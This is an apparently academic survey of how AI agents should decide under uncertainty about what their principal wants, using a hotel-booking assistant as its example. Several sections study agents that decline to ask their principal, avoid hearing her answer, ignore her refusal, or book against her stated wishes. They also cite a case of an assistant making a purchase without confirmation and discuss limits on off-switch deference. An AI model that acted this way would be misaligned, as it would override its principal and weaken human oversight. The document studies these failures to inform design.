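E[ h(f(X)) × (q(f(X)) − f(X)) ] = 0

for each of those tests. Q plays the part of a credal set. The robust policy is the one whose expected utility is highest in the worst reality in Q. If the forecaster passes every test, Q contains only the reality in which the forecasts are exactly right, and the robust policy is the best response. If no test is known to hold, Q contains every reality and the agent ignores the forecast.

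### One test for each action

Far fewer tests are enough to make best response optimal. Suppose a stay is worth 30 to a guest who likes the hotel and −20 to one who doesn't, and asking costs 5. If a guest likes the hotel with probability p, booking is worth 50p − 20 and asking is worth 30p − 5. Rob's best response is to do nothing when p is below about 17%, ask when p is between 17% and 75%, and book when p is above 75%. Decision calibration requires Rob's forecasts to be right on average within each of these three ranges, so there is one test for each action.

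Suppose that when Rob books, half of its forecasts are 76% and half are 84%. Decision calibration ensures that guests like 80% of these hotels overall, but it doesn't ensure that they like 76% of the first half and 84% of the second. The table compares the best response with a policy that asks when the forecast is 76%.

| How often guests like the hotel at each forecast | Book at both | Ask at 76%, book at 84% |
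|---|---|---|
| 76% and 84%, as forecast | 20 | 19.9 |
| 62% and 98% | 20 | 21.3 |
| 98% and 62% | 20 | 17.7 |

Booking at both forecasts is worth 20 in every row, because Rob always takes the same action and only the overall rate matters. No policy can beat the best response if the forecasts are exactly right, and Rob cannot rule out that they are, so no other policy has a higher minimum. Kiyani and colleagues prove this for any finite number of actions.

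This guarantee is weaker than the one for full calibration, but much easier to obtain. Full calibration would rule out the second row, where Rob would gain by asking at 76%. The weaker guarantee still holds if the forecaster passes further tests, so one forecaster can serve many principals if it passes the tests for each principal's decision.

Rob should be more cautious when the forecaster is not decision calibrated. Suppose Rob knows only that forecasts between 60% and 90% are right on average, and that they average 72%. The robust policy is to treat every forecast in that range as 72%. Rob should therefore ask even when the forecast is 88%, although booking would be the best response if Rob took that forecast at face value.

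### What robustness gained and lost

Kiyani and colleagues compared the two policies on two prediction problems. In one, a small neural network predicted daily demand for rental bikes and the decision maker chose among three staffing levels. In the other, a network predicted California house values and the decision maker chose among three levels of investment. The robust policy relied only on the test h(v) = v, which weights each error by the forecast itself. Training a network of this kind to minimise squared error makes it pass this test automatically, at least approximately.

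| Average utility | Best response | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, after a harmful shift | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Houses, ordinary test data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Houses, after a harmful shift | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, the robust policy achieved about 2% less utility than the best response for bikes and 4% less for houses. After the shift, it achieved about 5% and 7% more. The researchers built each shift to hurt the best response as much as the test allowed, so these gains are not typical of what happens when conditions change. If the data could only be ordinary or shifted in this way, a decision maker who maximises expected utility would prefer the robust policy only if the probability of the shift were above 37% for bikes or 45% for houses.

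### Matching the representation to the agent

If best response and worst-case planning can both be right, a designer needs to know which situation the agent is in. Simeone distinguishes five:

| What the agent has | What it seeks | What it should use |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | A high average | The probability distribution |
| The true probabilities | A floor that it meets with a chosen probability | A prediction set |
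| A forecaster that it cannot change | A high average | The forecasts, if they are calibrated |
| Past cases, but no model of them | A dependable minimum for expected utility | A credal set around the observed frequencies |
| Past cases and a trusted model with unknown parameters | A high average | A Bayesian average over the parameters |

The fourth row shows how data can determine the size of a credal set. An estimate of an action's utility taken straight from past cases is too high about half the time. Simeone therefore includes every distribution within a distance r of the observed frequencies, where

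r = √[ (m ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

Here m is the number of possible outcomes, n is the number of past cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the set misses the truth. Suppose 85 of 100 similar guests liked a hotel of this kind. If Rob takes that rate at face value, booking is worth 22.5 and asking is worth 20.5, so he books. With δ = 5%, r is about 0.15, so the true rate could be as low as 70%. At that rate, booking is worth 15.1 and asking is worth 16.1, so Rob asks. If 850 of 1,000 guests liked it, the lowest rate in the set is 80%, and Rob books.

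This answers much of the complaint that the size of a credal set is arbitrary. Someone still has to choose δ, though, and the formula requires independent cases from one unchanging source. It also doesn't settle whether Rob belongs in the fourth row or, as a Bayesian would say, the last.

Simeone also takes up conditional value at risk, the measure of severity that Kiyani and colleagues left out of scope. At a 10% error rate, it is the average utility over the worst 10% of cases. For the earlier booking with a 5% chance of −1,000 and a value at risk of 20, it is −490. That figure is also the lowest expected utility over a credal set containing every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the original does. An agent that chooses by this measure is therefore using maxmin expected utility.

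### Credal sets with coverage

Simeone's formula needs many records of the same kind of case. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) instead uses conformal prediction to build a credal set for each new case. The method starts from examples that many people have labelled, so each has a distribution of answers. An example's score is the distance between the predicted distribution and the actual one. Past scores fix a threshold in the usual way, and the credal set contains every distribution whose distance from the new prediction is within that threshold. If the cases are exchangeable, the set contains the true distribution with at least the chosen frequency.

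The method produced valid sets when tested on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which people disagree about whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. But the sets could be large. In three examples with an 80% target, they took up 6% to 47% of all possible distributions, depending on the example and the score.

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, add a step that turns the credal set back into a set of answers. They look for the smallest set of answers that has a probability of at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the credal set. If the credal set has coverage 1 − α, the answers have coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or about 90% when α and δ are both 5%. They tested this on simulated data, skin conditions that experts had rated as low, medium or high risk,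 and photographs labelled by 50 people. Coverage met its targets on all three, usually with smaller sets than an earlier method. In both skin cases they describe in detail, though, the credal set still included a distribution in which the risk was certain to be "medium".

If a credal set contains the truth, it can also be used to guarantee coverage in each case, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. Suppose Rob thinks Alice wants hotel A with probability 60%, and that the probabilities for B and C are either 35% and 5% or 5% and 35%. If he averages the two distributions, A and B total 80%. But they total only 65% under the second distribution, so a fixed set needs all three hotels to guarantee 80% coverage. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) show how to find the smallest sets that reach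 the target coverage under every distribution in a credal set, with some answers included at random. If the credal set may miss the truth, they recalibrate on past cases, and coverage is then guaranteed only on average.

Building credal sets also increasingly takes less computation. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) produces a range of plausible probabilities for each answer without training many models, a requirement that had made the approach impractical for some large models. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds on this work and derives the ranges from how well different predictions fit the training data.

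Rob needs to know what Alice in particular wants, but a distribution of labels describes a group. If 60% of annotators would like a hotel, the 60% measures disagreement among annotators. Rob can learn a good deal about guests in general from a credal set that covers the annotators' distribution nine times out of ten, but he may still be unsure what Alice wants.

### How well agents know their own chances

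*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* measured the calibration of four language models at each step of their tasks. Two models answered questions by searching documents, with a limit of six steps, and the other two did simulated household chores, with a limit of 50. At every step, the model stated the probability that it would complete the task. The table gives the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

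| Model and task | Success rate | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although the figure for Gemini is based on only 13 late steps. One reason is that successful chore runs tended to finish early. An agent still working at step 45 had probably failed, but its stated confidence did not fall accordingly.

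For the chores, the step count predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Given one successful and one failed run, a forecast based on the step count gave the successful run the higher probability about 75% of the time. Qwen's stated confidence did so 53% of the time, and Llama's did so 29% of the time, which is worse than chance. On the questions, stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones somewhat better than the step count did, but its probabilities were less accurate.

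The usual fix is to adjust the stated probabilities until they match the results pooled across all steps. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the average error from 12.5 points to 2.8, but the late overconfidence hardly changed, because early and late errors had opposite signs and partly cancelled out. Llama's adjusted forecasts became almost perfectly calibrated, but only because they were close to 11% at every step, so they don't help an agent decide when to ask.

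The theorem about best response still holds here, because policies that use only the forecast can't account for late overconfidence. If Rob's forecasts of approval were off by as much as Qwen's late ones in the chores, Rob might book at a forecast of 80% when the true rate was 38%. Booking would then be worth −1, and asking would be worth 6.4. Rob would have to test its forecasts at early and late steps separately to detect this error.

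The study covers three open-weight models and one commercial model, and its conclusions are limited to those configurations. It measured confidence in finishing a task, not confidence about what a principal wants. Still, a designer who wants to rely on best response should check the agent's calibration at each stage of the task.

### When the past stops resembling the future

Prediction sets need exchangeable cases, though not a calibrated model. A new principal can still meet this condition. If Alice is a random draw from the same pool of users as Rob's past guests, 90% coverage holds on average across users. But coverage could be 98% for four fifths of users and 58% for the rest, and Alice might belong to either group. The number of past guests matters as well as the number of stays, because 1,000 stays by ten people are weak evidence about an eleventh.

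The new users may differ from the old ones in ways Rob can see. For example, more of them may be families, in which case Rob can give past stays by families more weight. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that this restores coverage if each past case is weighted by how much more common its features have become. It works only if families still want what they used to want.

A change in what Alice wants is harder to handle. If the change shifts no event's probability by more than 5 percentage points, a threshold that gave 90% coverage still gives at least 85%, but Rob rarely knows in advance how large the change will be. Simeone distinguishes two kinds of change and would put a credal set around the old distribution. Alice may start to want quieter hotels, or she may want the same hotels but mean something different by "quiet". The guarantee holds if the set is wide enough to cover whichever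 change occurs. Lekeufack and colleagues' limit on the average loss holds under any change, but it guarantees little about the next few decisions.

Coverage can also fail when neither the principal nor the question has changed. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models that answered multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them answers attributed to other agents. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% when all the others gave the same wrong answer, but rose when they disagreed or were right.

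The social pressure changed the models' confidence in the correct answer but left the questions the same, so weighting past cases gives them all equal weight and does not help. Hu and Su restored 90% coverage by calibrating under the same pressure, but the sets grew so much that a system acting only on single-answer sets acted in 3.6% of cases, compared with 44.6% without the pressure. The repair also requires the designer to foresee the pressure. An assistant that reads messages from a hotel's sales agent could face similar pressure, and a credal set or a calibrated forecast derived from the same confidences would be no safer.

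### Errors over many steps

An agent that books a trip may have to make twenty guesses about what its principal wants. If each prediction set has 95% coverage and the errors are independent, the guarantee holds at each step, but all twenty sets contain the truth only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Errors are seldom independent, and calibration at each step does not show how they are related. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the example of a task that requires two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, so a 50% forecast for each is perfectly calibrated. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the forecasts gives 25% in both cases.

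In practice, success at one step is often correlated with success at the next, so the product rule can underestimate how often an agent succeeds. When Qwen3.5-9B did household chores, multiplying the success rates for the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent completed all 20 without a wrong step 62% of the time. However, once it had taken a step that moved it further from its goal, it completed the chore only 10% of the time. On average, that first mistake came about a third of the way through, and the agent's confidence in the action was 86%.

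A designer who does not know how the errors are related can only add up the error rates. For twenty steps at 5% each, the total is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A 90% guarantee for the whole task requires an error rate of 0.5% at each step, and Rob would then need at least 199 past cases before its sets could exclude anything. Ren and colleagues' robot avoids this problem because its designers calibrated on complete tasks instead of single steps.

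### When the true answer is something a person said

A weather forecaster can check whether it rained, but Rob cannot check U directly. It can only record what Alice said about a hotel, or which one she chose from the options it showed her. If it calibrates on those records, its guarantees apply to the records, not to U.

How much this matters depends on how Alice errs. Suppose Rob's sets contain her stated answer 90% of the time, and her stated answer is wrong 10% of the time. With no further assumptions, the sets contain the true answer at least 80% of the time. Javanmardi and colleagues expect random errors to do less harm than this in practice, because such errors tend to make the sets larger. But the researchers can guarantee how often the sets contain the true answer only if the errors have a known limit.

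That guarantee can make the intervals too wide to be useful. Suppose guests report the value of a stay to within 10 points of the truth 95% of the time. To keep 90% coverage of the true value, Rob has to calibrate for an error rate of 5.3% and then raise the threshold by 10. With 19 past stays, he has to use the largest score instead of the 18th. The 18th score was 40 in the earlier example, so the new threshold is at least 50. For a hotel with a predicted value of 10, the interval then runs from −40 to 60, which is the full range, so Rob has learned nothing about Alice's hotel from its records.

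Systematic errors are worse because more data does not reduce them. If polite guests all report 10 points more than a stay was worth, a floor of −30 is really a floor of −40, no matter how many guests Rob has heard from. Caprio and colleagues' guarantee has a related limit, because it depends on how they combine the annotators' opinions and assumes that the same annotators would judge the new case.

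Rob's own choices also affect which records are missing. When asking has a cost of 5, Rob asks only if its forecast is between 17% and 75%. Alice's answers can show whether forecasts in that range are right on average, but decision calibration also requires the forecasts that lead Rob to book or do nothing to be right on average. After a booking, Alice may not say what she thought. After doing nothing, Rob never finds out whether she would have enjoyed the stay. If Rob wrongly believes that she dislikes small hotels, it will not suggest one, so it will never get a record that shows the mistake.

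*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives the agent a separate prediction set for the outcome of each action, since what happens can depend on what the agent does. The agent then takes the action whose set has the best worst case. This fits Rob's situation better than a single set, but Rob still sees only the outcome of the action it took. A set calibrated on the hotels Rob chose to ask about may not cover the ones it booked without asking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends either correcting for this selection or measuring calibration with the agent's own rule for stopping and intervening switched off. The correction requires some data from cases where Rob would not normally have asked, which it could get by occasionally asking at random.

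Random questions fill in missing answers but do not correct false ones. Suppose Alice says she likes lively hotels, but she sleeps badly in every one. A forecaster could predict her answers perfectly and still keep booking rooms that are bad for her. Rob could keep a credal set with one theory in which her answers are accurate and another in which she overrates lively hotels, much as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail considers both harm and recorded harm. Maxmin would then protect her under either theory. But her answers fit both theories equally well, so Rob would need other evidence, such as how she slept, to choose between them.

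## Will a cautious agent want to ask?

Making an agent cautious may not lead it to consult people more, although designers often do it for that reason. If an answer can be wrong or hard to interpret, an agent may have a reason not to ask for it. Some cautious decision rules even lead an agent to avoid answers it could get without using any time or other resources.

As Neth points out, the proof that a robot always defers in the off-switch game rests on three assumptions. Good's theorem also makes two of them, that the agent maximises expected utility and that it is certain to update by Bayes' rule. The third is that the robot has accurate access to what the human prefers, and Neth doubts that real agents will meet this one either.

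### When the answer may be wrong

Take the confident Rob, whose curve for U is flat from −10 to 90, so that booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. Now suppose Rob mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, with probability e, and has to do whatever it hears. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

The value of asking falls below 40 at the 1.2% error rate limit mentioned earlier. With an error rate of 2%, asking is worth 39.68, so Rob does better to book straight away.

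The same calculation works for other curves. Let G be the expected gain from booking and L the expected loss, so that booking is worth G − L. If that is positive, obeying an unreliable answer beats booking only when

e < L / (G + L).

The limit is about 1 in 10,000 for a Rob whose curve runs from −1 to 99. However rare the errors are, a sufficiently confident agent will estimate that it does better by not deferring.

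An engineer can repair a noisy microphone, but Alice may also lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. Rob's designers could build it to assume that she never does these things. Neth replies that this would handicap it in any task that requires an accurate model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

An agent that is free to weigh the answer avoids this loss. If the error rate is 2% and Rob hears a "no", there is still a 16% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and booking is worth about 2.8. Rob therefore books the hotel whatever the answer, which makes the question useless. Asking is worth 40, the same as not asking, so Good's theorem still holds.

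That may be the right thing to do if Rob's confidence is justified. Neth objects that the off-switch game was meant to protect people from an agent whose designers had described their preferences wrongly. If answers can mislead, the protection depends on the agent's prior beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs are presumably just as hard to get right.

Neth borrows Russell's example of a robot confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. A defender of expected utility could reply that the large possible loss from such a plan raises the error rate Rob should tolerate. Suppose the confident Rob gives a 1% chance to an outcome worth −1,000. L then rises from 0.5 to about 10.5, and Rob should defer as long as fewer than 21% of answers are wrong. But this protection works only if Rob's prior includes a realistic probability of disaster.

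### When the agent doubts its own updating

An agent must also use the answer correctly. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent that has a single probability distribution and maximises expected utility can still be required to refuse free information if it gives some probability to updating on it wrongly. This holds even if the agent would never actually update wrongly.

Suppose the confident Rob thinks that, with probability q, it will process Alice's answer backwards, so that a "no" convinces it that she wants the hotel and a "yes" that she doesn't. The arithmetic is the same as for mishearing, so asking is worth 40.5 − 41q. This time, being free to weigh the answer doesn't protect Rob, because Rob may weigh it wrongly. If q is above 1.2%, Rob should refuse to hear Alice even if asking her has no other drawback.

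Neth gives two reasons to expect such doubts in AI agents. First, exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and so is approximating it. Second, any agent is a physical system that can malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced agent would know this about itself. Hu and Su found that language models can become less reliable after reading other agents' wrong answers, which suggests a more everyday version of the problem. A model that knew this about itself would have a reason not to read some messages.

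### A reply that could mean either thing

Credal sets create a different problem. Suppose Rob has a plan that Alice likes with probability 0.5. It is worth 3 to her if she likes it and −2 if she doesn't, so carrying it out has an expected value of 0.5. When Rob asks her, she says either "If you like" or "Up to you". One is her polite yes and the other is her polite no, but Rob knows nothing about which is which.

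Let h be the probability that "If you like" means yes, and suppose Alice's habit of speech has nothing to do with whether she likes this plan. If she says "If you like", the probability that she likes the plan becomes h. If she says "Up to you", it becomes 1 − h. Rob's credal set contains a distribution for every value of h from 0 to 1. Before she replies, every distribution in the set gives the plan a 50% chance of pleasing her, but after either reply the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*.

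After Alice replies, the plan's expected utility ranges from −2 to 3, so a maxmin Rob declines it and gets 0. Rob can foresee this, and going ahead without asking is worth 0.5, so it would give up anything less than 0.5 to avoid hearing her reply.

A Rob with a single distribution would not do this. If it thought both habits equally likely, it would learn nothing from the reply and would carry out the plan as before. If it thought that "If you like" meant yes with probability 0.8, it would go ahead only after hearing that phrase, and the reply would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

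Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, work through an urn example with the same structure and explain it by comparing the credal set to a committee. In Alice's case, one member is sure that "If you like" means yes, and another is sure that it means no. If either could decide alone, hearing the reply would raise the expected utility from 0.5 to 1.5. But both know that, after either reply, the committee will side with whichever of them is more pessimistic and decline the plan, so both vote against hearing the reply.

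Milder doubts can have the same effect. Suppose the confident Rob knows only that Alice's answers are wrong between 0% and 5% of the time. After a "no", booking is worth between −5 and 11, so a maxmin Rob doesn't book. It therefore expects to follow Alice's answer, which is worth 38.45 in the worst case, when the error rate is 5%. Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob would give up as much as 1.55 to avoid a free answer. A Bayesian Rob that thought every error rate in the range equally likely would book even after a "no", so it would lose nothing by listening.

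### Where dilation comes from

Pedersen and Wheeler show in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation can occur only if the agent's evidence leaves open some dependence between the signal and the thing it wants to know. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first, but nobody knows how strongly or in which direction. The first toss has a 50% chance of being heads, but once an observer has seen the second toss, that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the second toss might always match the first or never match it.

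Alice's reply works the same way. "If you like" is evidence that she likes the plan when h is above 0.5, and evidence that she doesn't when h is below 0.5. If Rob knew that her choice of phrase had nothing to do with her wishes, h would be 0.5 and her reply would leave the probability at 50%.

Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation proper if it arises in a model that correctly represents what the agent knows about how events are related, and improper otherwise. A designer who let h range from 0 to 1 for a plain English "yes" would cause improper dilation, because Rob has plenty of evidence about what people mean by "yes".

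Rob doesn't need to be certain of the meaning either. With the payoffs above, a maxmin Rob welcomes the reply if every distribution in its set gives the same reading of "If you like" a probability above 60%, because even in the worst case the reply is then worth more than the 0.5 that Rob would get without it. Training Rob on how people actually speak would therefore remove much of the aversion to answers in this example. The aversion would remain if Rob had no idea what Alice meant.

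### Why some rules make information unwelcome

The problem also arises with plain facts. With Ellsberg's urn, a maxmin player prefers betting on "blue or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to betting on "red or yellow", whose chance of winning could be as low as 1/3. Suppose someone offers to tell the player, before they choose, whether the marble is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of blue could be zero, so the player would choose red. Accepting the information therefore amounts to betting on "red or yellow", so the player would rather not be told.

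Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces such cases to violations of the sure-thing principle. Leonard Savage illustrated this principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and also if he knew the Republicans would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Expected utility theory obeys the principle. Theories that allow Ellsberg's pattern of choices violate it, and Pettigrew shows how an agent that violates it can end up paying to avoid information.

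An agent with a single probability distribution can also break the principle. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* for people who care especially about bad outcomes. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better one. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value instead of half.

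Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives a numerical case with this formula. In a version for Rob, Alice may or may not go on a trip, and Rob has to choose between two bookings:

| | Trip in a quiet week (1/6) | Trip in a busy week (1/3) | No trip (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First booking | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second booking | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With r(p) = p², the first booking is worth 0.28 and the second 0.14, so Rob takes the first. If Rob learns that the trip is going ahead, the bookings are worth 1.11 and 1.22, and Rob switches to the second. Before asking whether the trip is on, Rob values that second booking at only 0.14, so Rob would rather not ask. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the second booking in either case and has no reason to avoid the answer.

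Buchak's agents avoid information because they give extra weight to the risk that it will mislead them. Neth notes that many people have this attitude to risk and might want their assistants to share it, so giving up the theories that allow it, in order to protect the value of asking, would also have a drawback.

### Committing to a plan before asking

All these agents avoid information because they expect to respond to it in a way that they now consider bad. They would have no reason to avoid it if they could settle their response in advance. For Rob and the ambiguous reply, there are four possible plans:

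| Plan | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|
| Go ahead after either reply | 0.5 |
| Decline after either reply | 0 |
| Go ahead only after "If you like" | −1 |
| Go ahead only after "Up to you" | −1 |

Rob can follow any of the four plans if it hears Alice's reply, but only the first two if it doesn't. If Rob is certain to follow the plan that looks best beforehand, it gets 0.5 whether or not it hears Alice, so it would not give up anything to avoid hearing her.

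Ye generalises this argument. With a more informative source, an agent can match the results of any plan it could follow with a less informative one, so its best plan is at least as good. This is true even when both sources are unreliable. Suppose Rob can get Alice's answer through a channel that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 80% of the time. Rob can reproduce the results of the worse channel by following the better channel's answer with probability 7/8 and doing the opposite otherwise. A committed agent should therefore prefer the clearer channel whenever both are free.

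The argument covers most alternatives to expected utility, provided that an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed. Ye notes that regret theory can violate this condition, and so can minimax regret, because removing an option can change how much the agent would regret choosing the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether such commitment is rational. Critics object that it can require an agent to act against the preferences it has when it acts. Defenders reply that it makes little sense to call a plan best and then abandon it when the foreseen event occurs. Ye leaves the question open. A designer can store the plan and prevent the agent from reconsidering it, an option people seldom have. The record that infra-Bayesian agents keep of what they would have earned in other branches serves a similar purpose.

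But commitment doesn't make an ambiguous answer useful, because the committed Rob goes ahead whatever Alice says. Commitment also works only for the replies that Rob foresaw. If Alice unexpectedly says that she has already booked something herself, Rob should reconsider.

### Sets that keep plans and choices consistent

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed another solution, which is to require that the credal set be *rectangular*. If the agent thinks several probabilities possible after one reply, and several after another, the set must contain every combination of them. A maxmin agent with such a set will later want to carry out the plan it preferred at the start.

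Rob's set for Alice's reply is not rectangular. If the chance that she likes the plan is 90% after "If you like", it has to be 10% after "Up to you". A rectangular set would also allow 10% after both replies, or 90% after both. But then the chance before the reply could be anything from 0 to 100%, instead of 50%, so the plan would be worth −2 at worst and Rob would decline it without asking. Rob would no longer give up anything to avoid the reply, but only because it had discarded its knowledge that the odds were even. It would also lose the 0.5 that a committed Rob keeps.

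A set is also rectangular only for a given sequence of questions, and a different question may require a different set. Designers can use this method when they know in advance what the agent will learn and in what order. It is less suitable for an assistant that chooses its questions as it goes.

### Rules that permit asking but don't require it

Bradley and Steele blame maxmin, not credal sets, and prefer the more permissive rule of maximality. After Alice's reply, neither going ahead nor declining is better under every distribution, so maximality permits both, and Rob cannot predict which it will choose. To the committee member who is sure that "If you like" means yes, hearing the reply could be worth −1, 0, 0.5 or 1.5, depending on what the committee then does. Paying a little to avoid the reply is worth just under 0.5. Since that lies within the range, neither option is clearly better,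 and maximality permits both hearing the reply and paying to avoid it.

Bradley and Steele prove that their version of the rule always permits hearing free evidence. Whatever the evidence is, the rule permits the action that each committee member would choose. By Good's theorem, each member must therefore accept that hearing the evidence could turn out at least as well as not hearing it. They argue that no plausible rule for credal sets does better. A rule that ranks every pair of options but violates the independence condition, as maxmin does, will sometimes require an agent to pay to avoid information.

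A program still needs a way to choose among permitted options. If it breaks ties by maxmin, the problem returns. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler describe a tie-break that avoids this. The agent first finds the options that are best under at least one distribution, then chooses among them using the least informative distribution in the set. For Alice's reply, that is the distribution with h = 0.5, so Rob goes ahead after either phrase and keeps its 0.5. A Bayesian could object that this agent falls back on a single distribution whenever its credal set doesn't settle the choice.

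Pedersen and Wheeler also doubt that rational agents must always accept free information. They think this depends on the agent's beliefs, values and goals.

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari tries to show that agents with credal sets value evidence, even if some would pay to avoid it. Suppose Rob learns only that a better-informed version of itself would find some bet favourable under every distribution in its set. Molinari proves that Rob must then find the bet favourable too. In this sense, an agent with a credal set always trusts its informed self, despite dilation. But the theorem does not depend on a decision rule, so a maxmin Rob could satisfy it and still refuse to hear Alice.

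The theorem suggests keeping to a default unless the answer gives a firm reason to change it. Molinari's result is equivalent to saying that Rob never expects to do worse than its default by switching whenever, once informed, it firmly prefers the alternative. Alice's ambiguous reply never gives Rob a firm preference, so if Rob's default was to go ahead, it would still go ahead.

The confident Rob, unsure whether Alice's error rate is nearer 0% or 5%, has no firm preference after she says "no", so its default determines what it does. It will book against her stated wishes if its default is to book, and respect them if its default is to do nothing.

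### Which questions to leave to which agent

A reliable answer to "Shall I book?" gives Rob the higher of U and 0 in every case. Under all the rules discussed here, he has no reason to refuse such an answer if it is free, because neither booking nor doing nothing can turn out better than following it. With r(p) = p², for example, a risk-weighted Rob whose curve runs from −40 to 60 would give up to 7.2 for the answer, close to the 8 that an expected-utility agent would give.

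For the plan worth 3 or −2, the table shows the most each agent would give up to hear Alice's reply. The agents without a credal set consider both habits of speech equally likely.

| Agent | Clear reply | Reply of unknown meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0 |
| Maxmin, choosing after the reply | 1 | Would give up 0.5 to avoid it |
| Maxmin, committed to a plan | 1 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | 0.75 | 0 |
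| Value at risk, 10% error rate | 0 | 0 |

The maxmin agent values a clear reply as much as the expected-utility agent does. A designer can therefore let it decide when to ask direct questions whose answers it can interpret reliably. For vaguer questions, the designer should have it choose its plan before it asks, or first find out what Alice's phrases mean.

A risk-weighted agent can also be trusted to ask directly whether the principal wants a plan. It is less reliable about asking background questions, such as whether a trip is going ahead, whose answers may change which risks it is willing to take. An agent that maximises value at risk still needs a separate rule for when to ask, such as KnowNo's.

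An expected-utility agent can decide whether to ask about routine matters, where it has good evidence about its principal's tastes and how reliable the answers are. On unfamiliar matters, its confidence may be misplaced, and the more confident it is, the fewer errors in the principal's answers it takes for the agent to ignore a refusal. For steps that nobody can undo, a fixed rule to get confirmation and obey the answer avoids relying on that confidence. The agent still has to recognise when the rule applies, which Operator failed to do when it bought the eggs.

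## When the principal's preferences are unsettled or in conflict

In the hotel example, the stay has a definite value to Alice, and Rob just doesn't know what it is. Sometimes there is no single definite value. Alice may never have worked out how much quiet matters to her compared with a short walk to her meetings. Or Rob may be booking for Alice and her colleague Ben, who want different hotels. A single probability distribution works well when Rob is uncertain about a settled preference, but it may not when the preference is unsettled or people disagree.

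The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test that separates an incomplete preference from indifference. Suppose someone cannot choose between a career in the military and one as a priest. If they thought the two equally good, a slightly higher military salary would lead them to choose the military. If they still cannot choose after the raise, they are not indifferent, and they don't prefer either career. Rob could run the same test by taking $5 off the price of one of two hotels.

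Philosophers disagree about what this hesitation is. Some think that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal, even if nobody can find out which. On that view, Rob can give each ranking a probability and maximise expected utility as before. Others think that the ranking is vague, that the options cannot be compared, or that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On these views, more evidence about Alice would not reveal a ranking. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich adds that reflection cannot make up for a lack of experience. If Alice has never slept in a hostel, thinking harder may not tell her how much she would mind it.

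A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference, an idea that goes back to the economist Robert Aumann in 1962. Alice prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. This resembles a credal set, but the members assign different values to outcomes rather than different probabilities. Prediction sets fit less well because there is no true answer for them to cover. Rob could only aim to cover whatever Alice eventually decides.

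### What forced answers teach a learner

Developers usually learn preferences by showing people two options and asking which is better, without letting them say they cannot compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing a choice makes rational people look irrational.

Their running example is an employee who handles refunds for an online shop. When a customer reports a faulty product and wants the money back, the employee can refund at once, refuse, or have the customer ship the product back for inspection, which costs an extra €2. Each outcome consists of the shop's cash flow and whether the decision followed its returns policy. Refusing keeps the money either way, but it follows the policy if the customer is lying about a working product and breaks it if the product is faulty and the customer is honest. An AI assistant learns from the employee's choices and can then recommend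 a different action, carry it out, or defer.

Suppose the employee has no fixed exchange rate between money and policy. For an honest customer, say that refusing is worth 10 for money and 0 for policy, and refunding is worth 0 for money and 10 for policy. To choose, the employee puts a weight w on money and 1 − w on policy. Benavoli and colleagues assume that this weight varies from one decision to the next. If it averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is above 0.5 about 69% of the time, so the employee refuses about 69% of these customers and refunds the rest, although the cases are identical. When the customer is lying, refusing is better for both money and policy, so the employee refuses every time.

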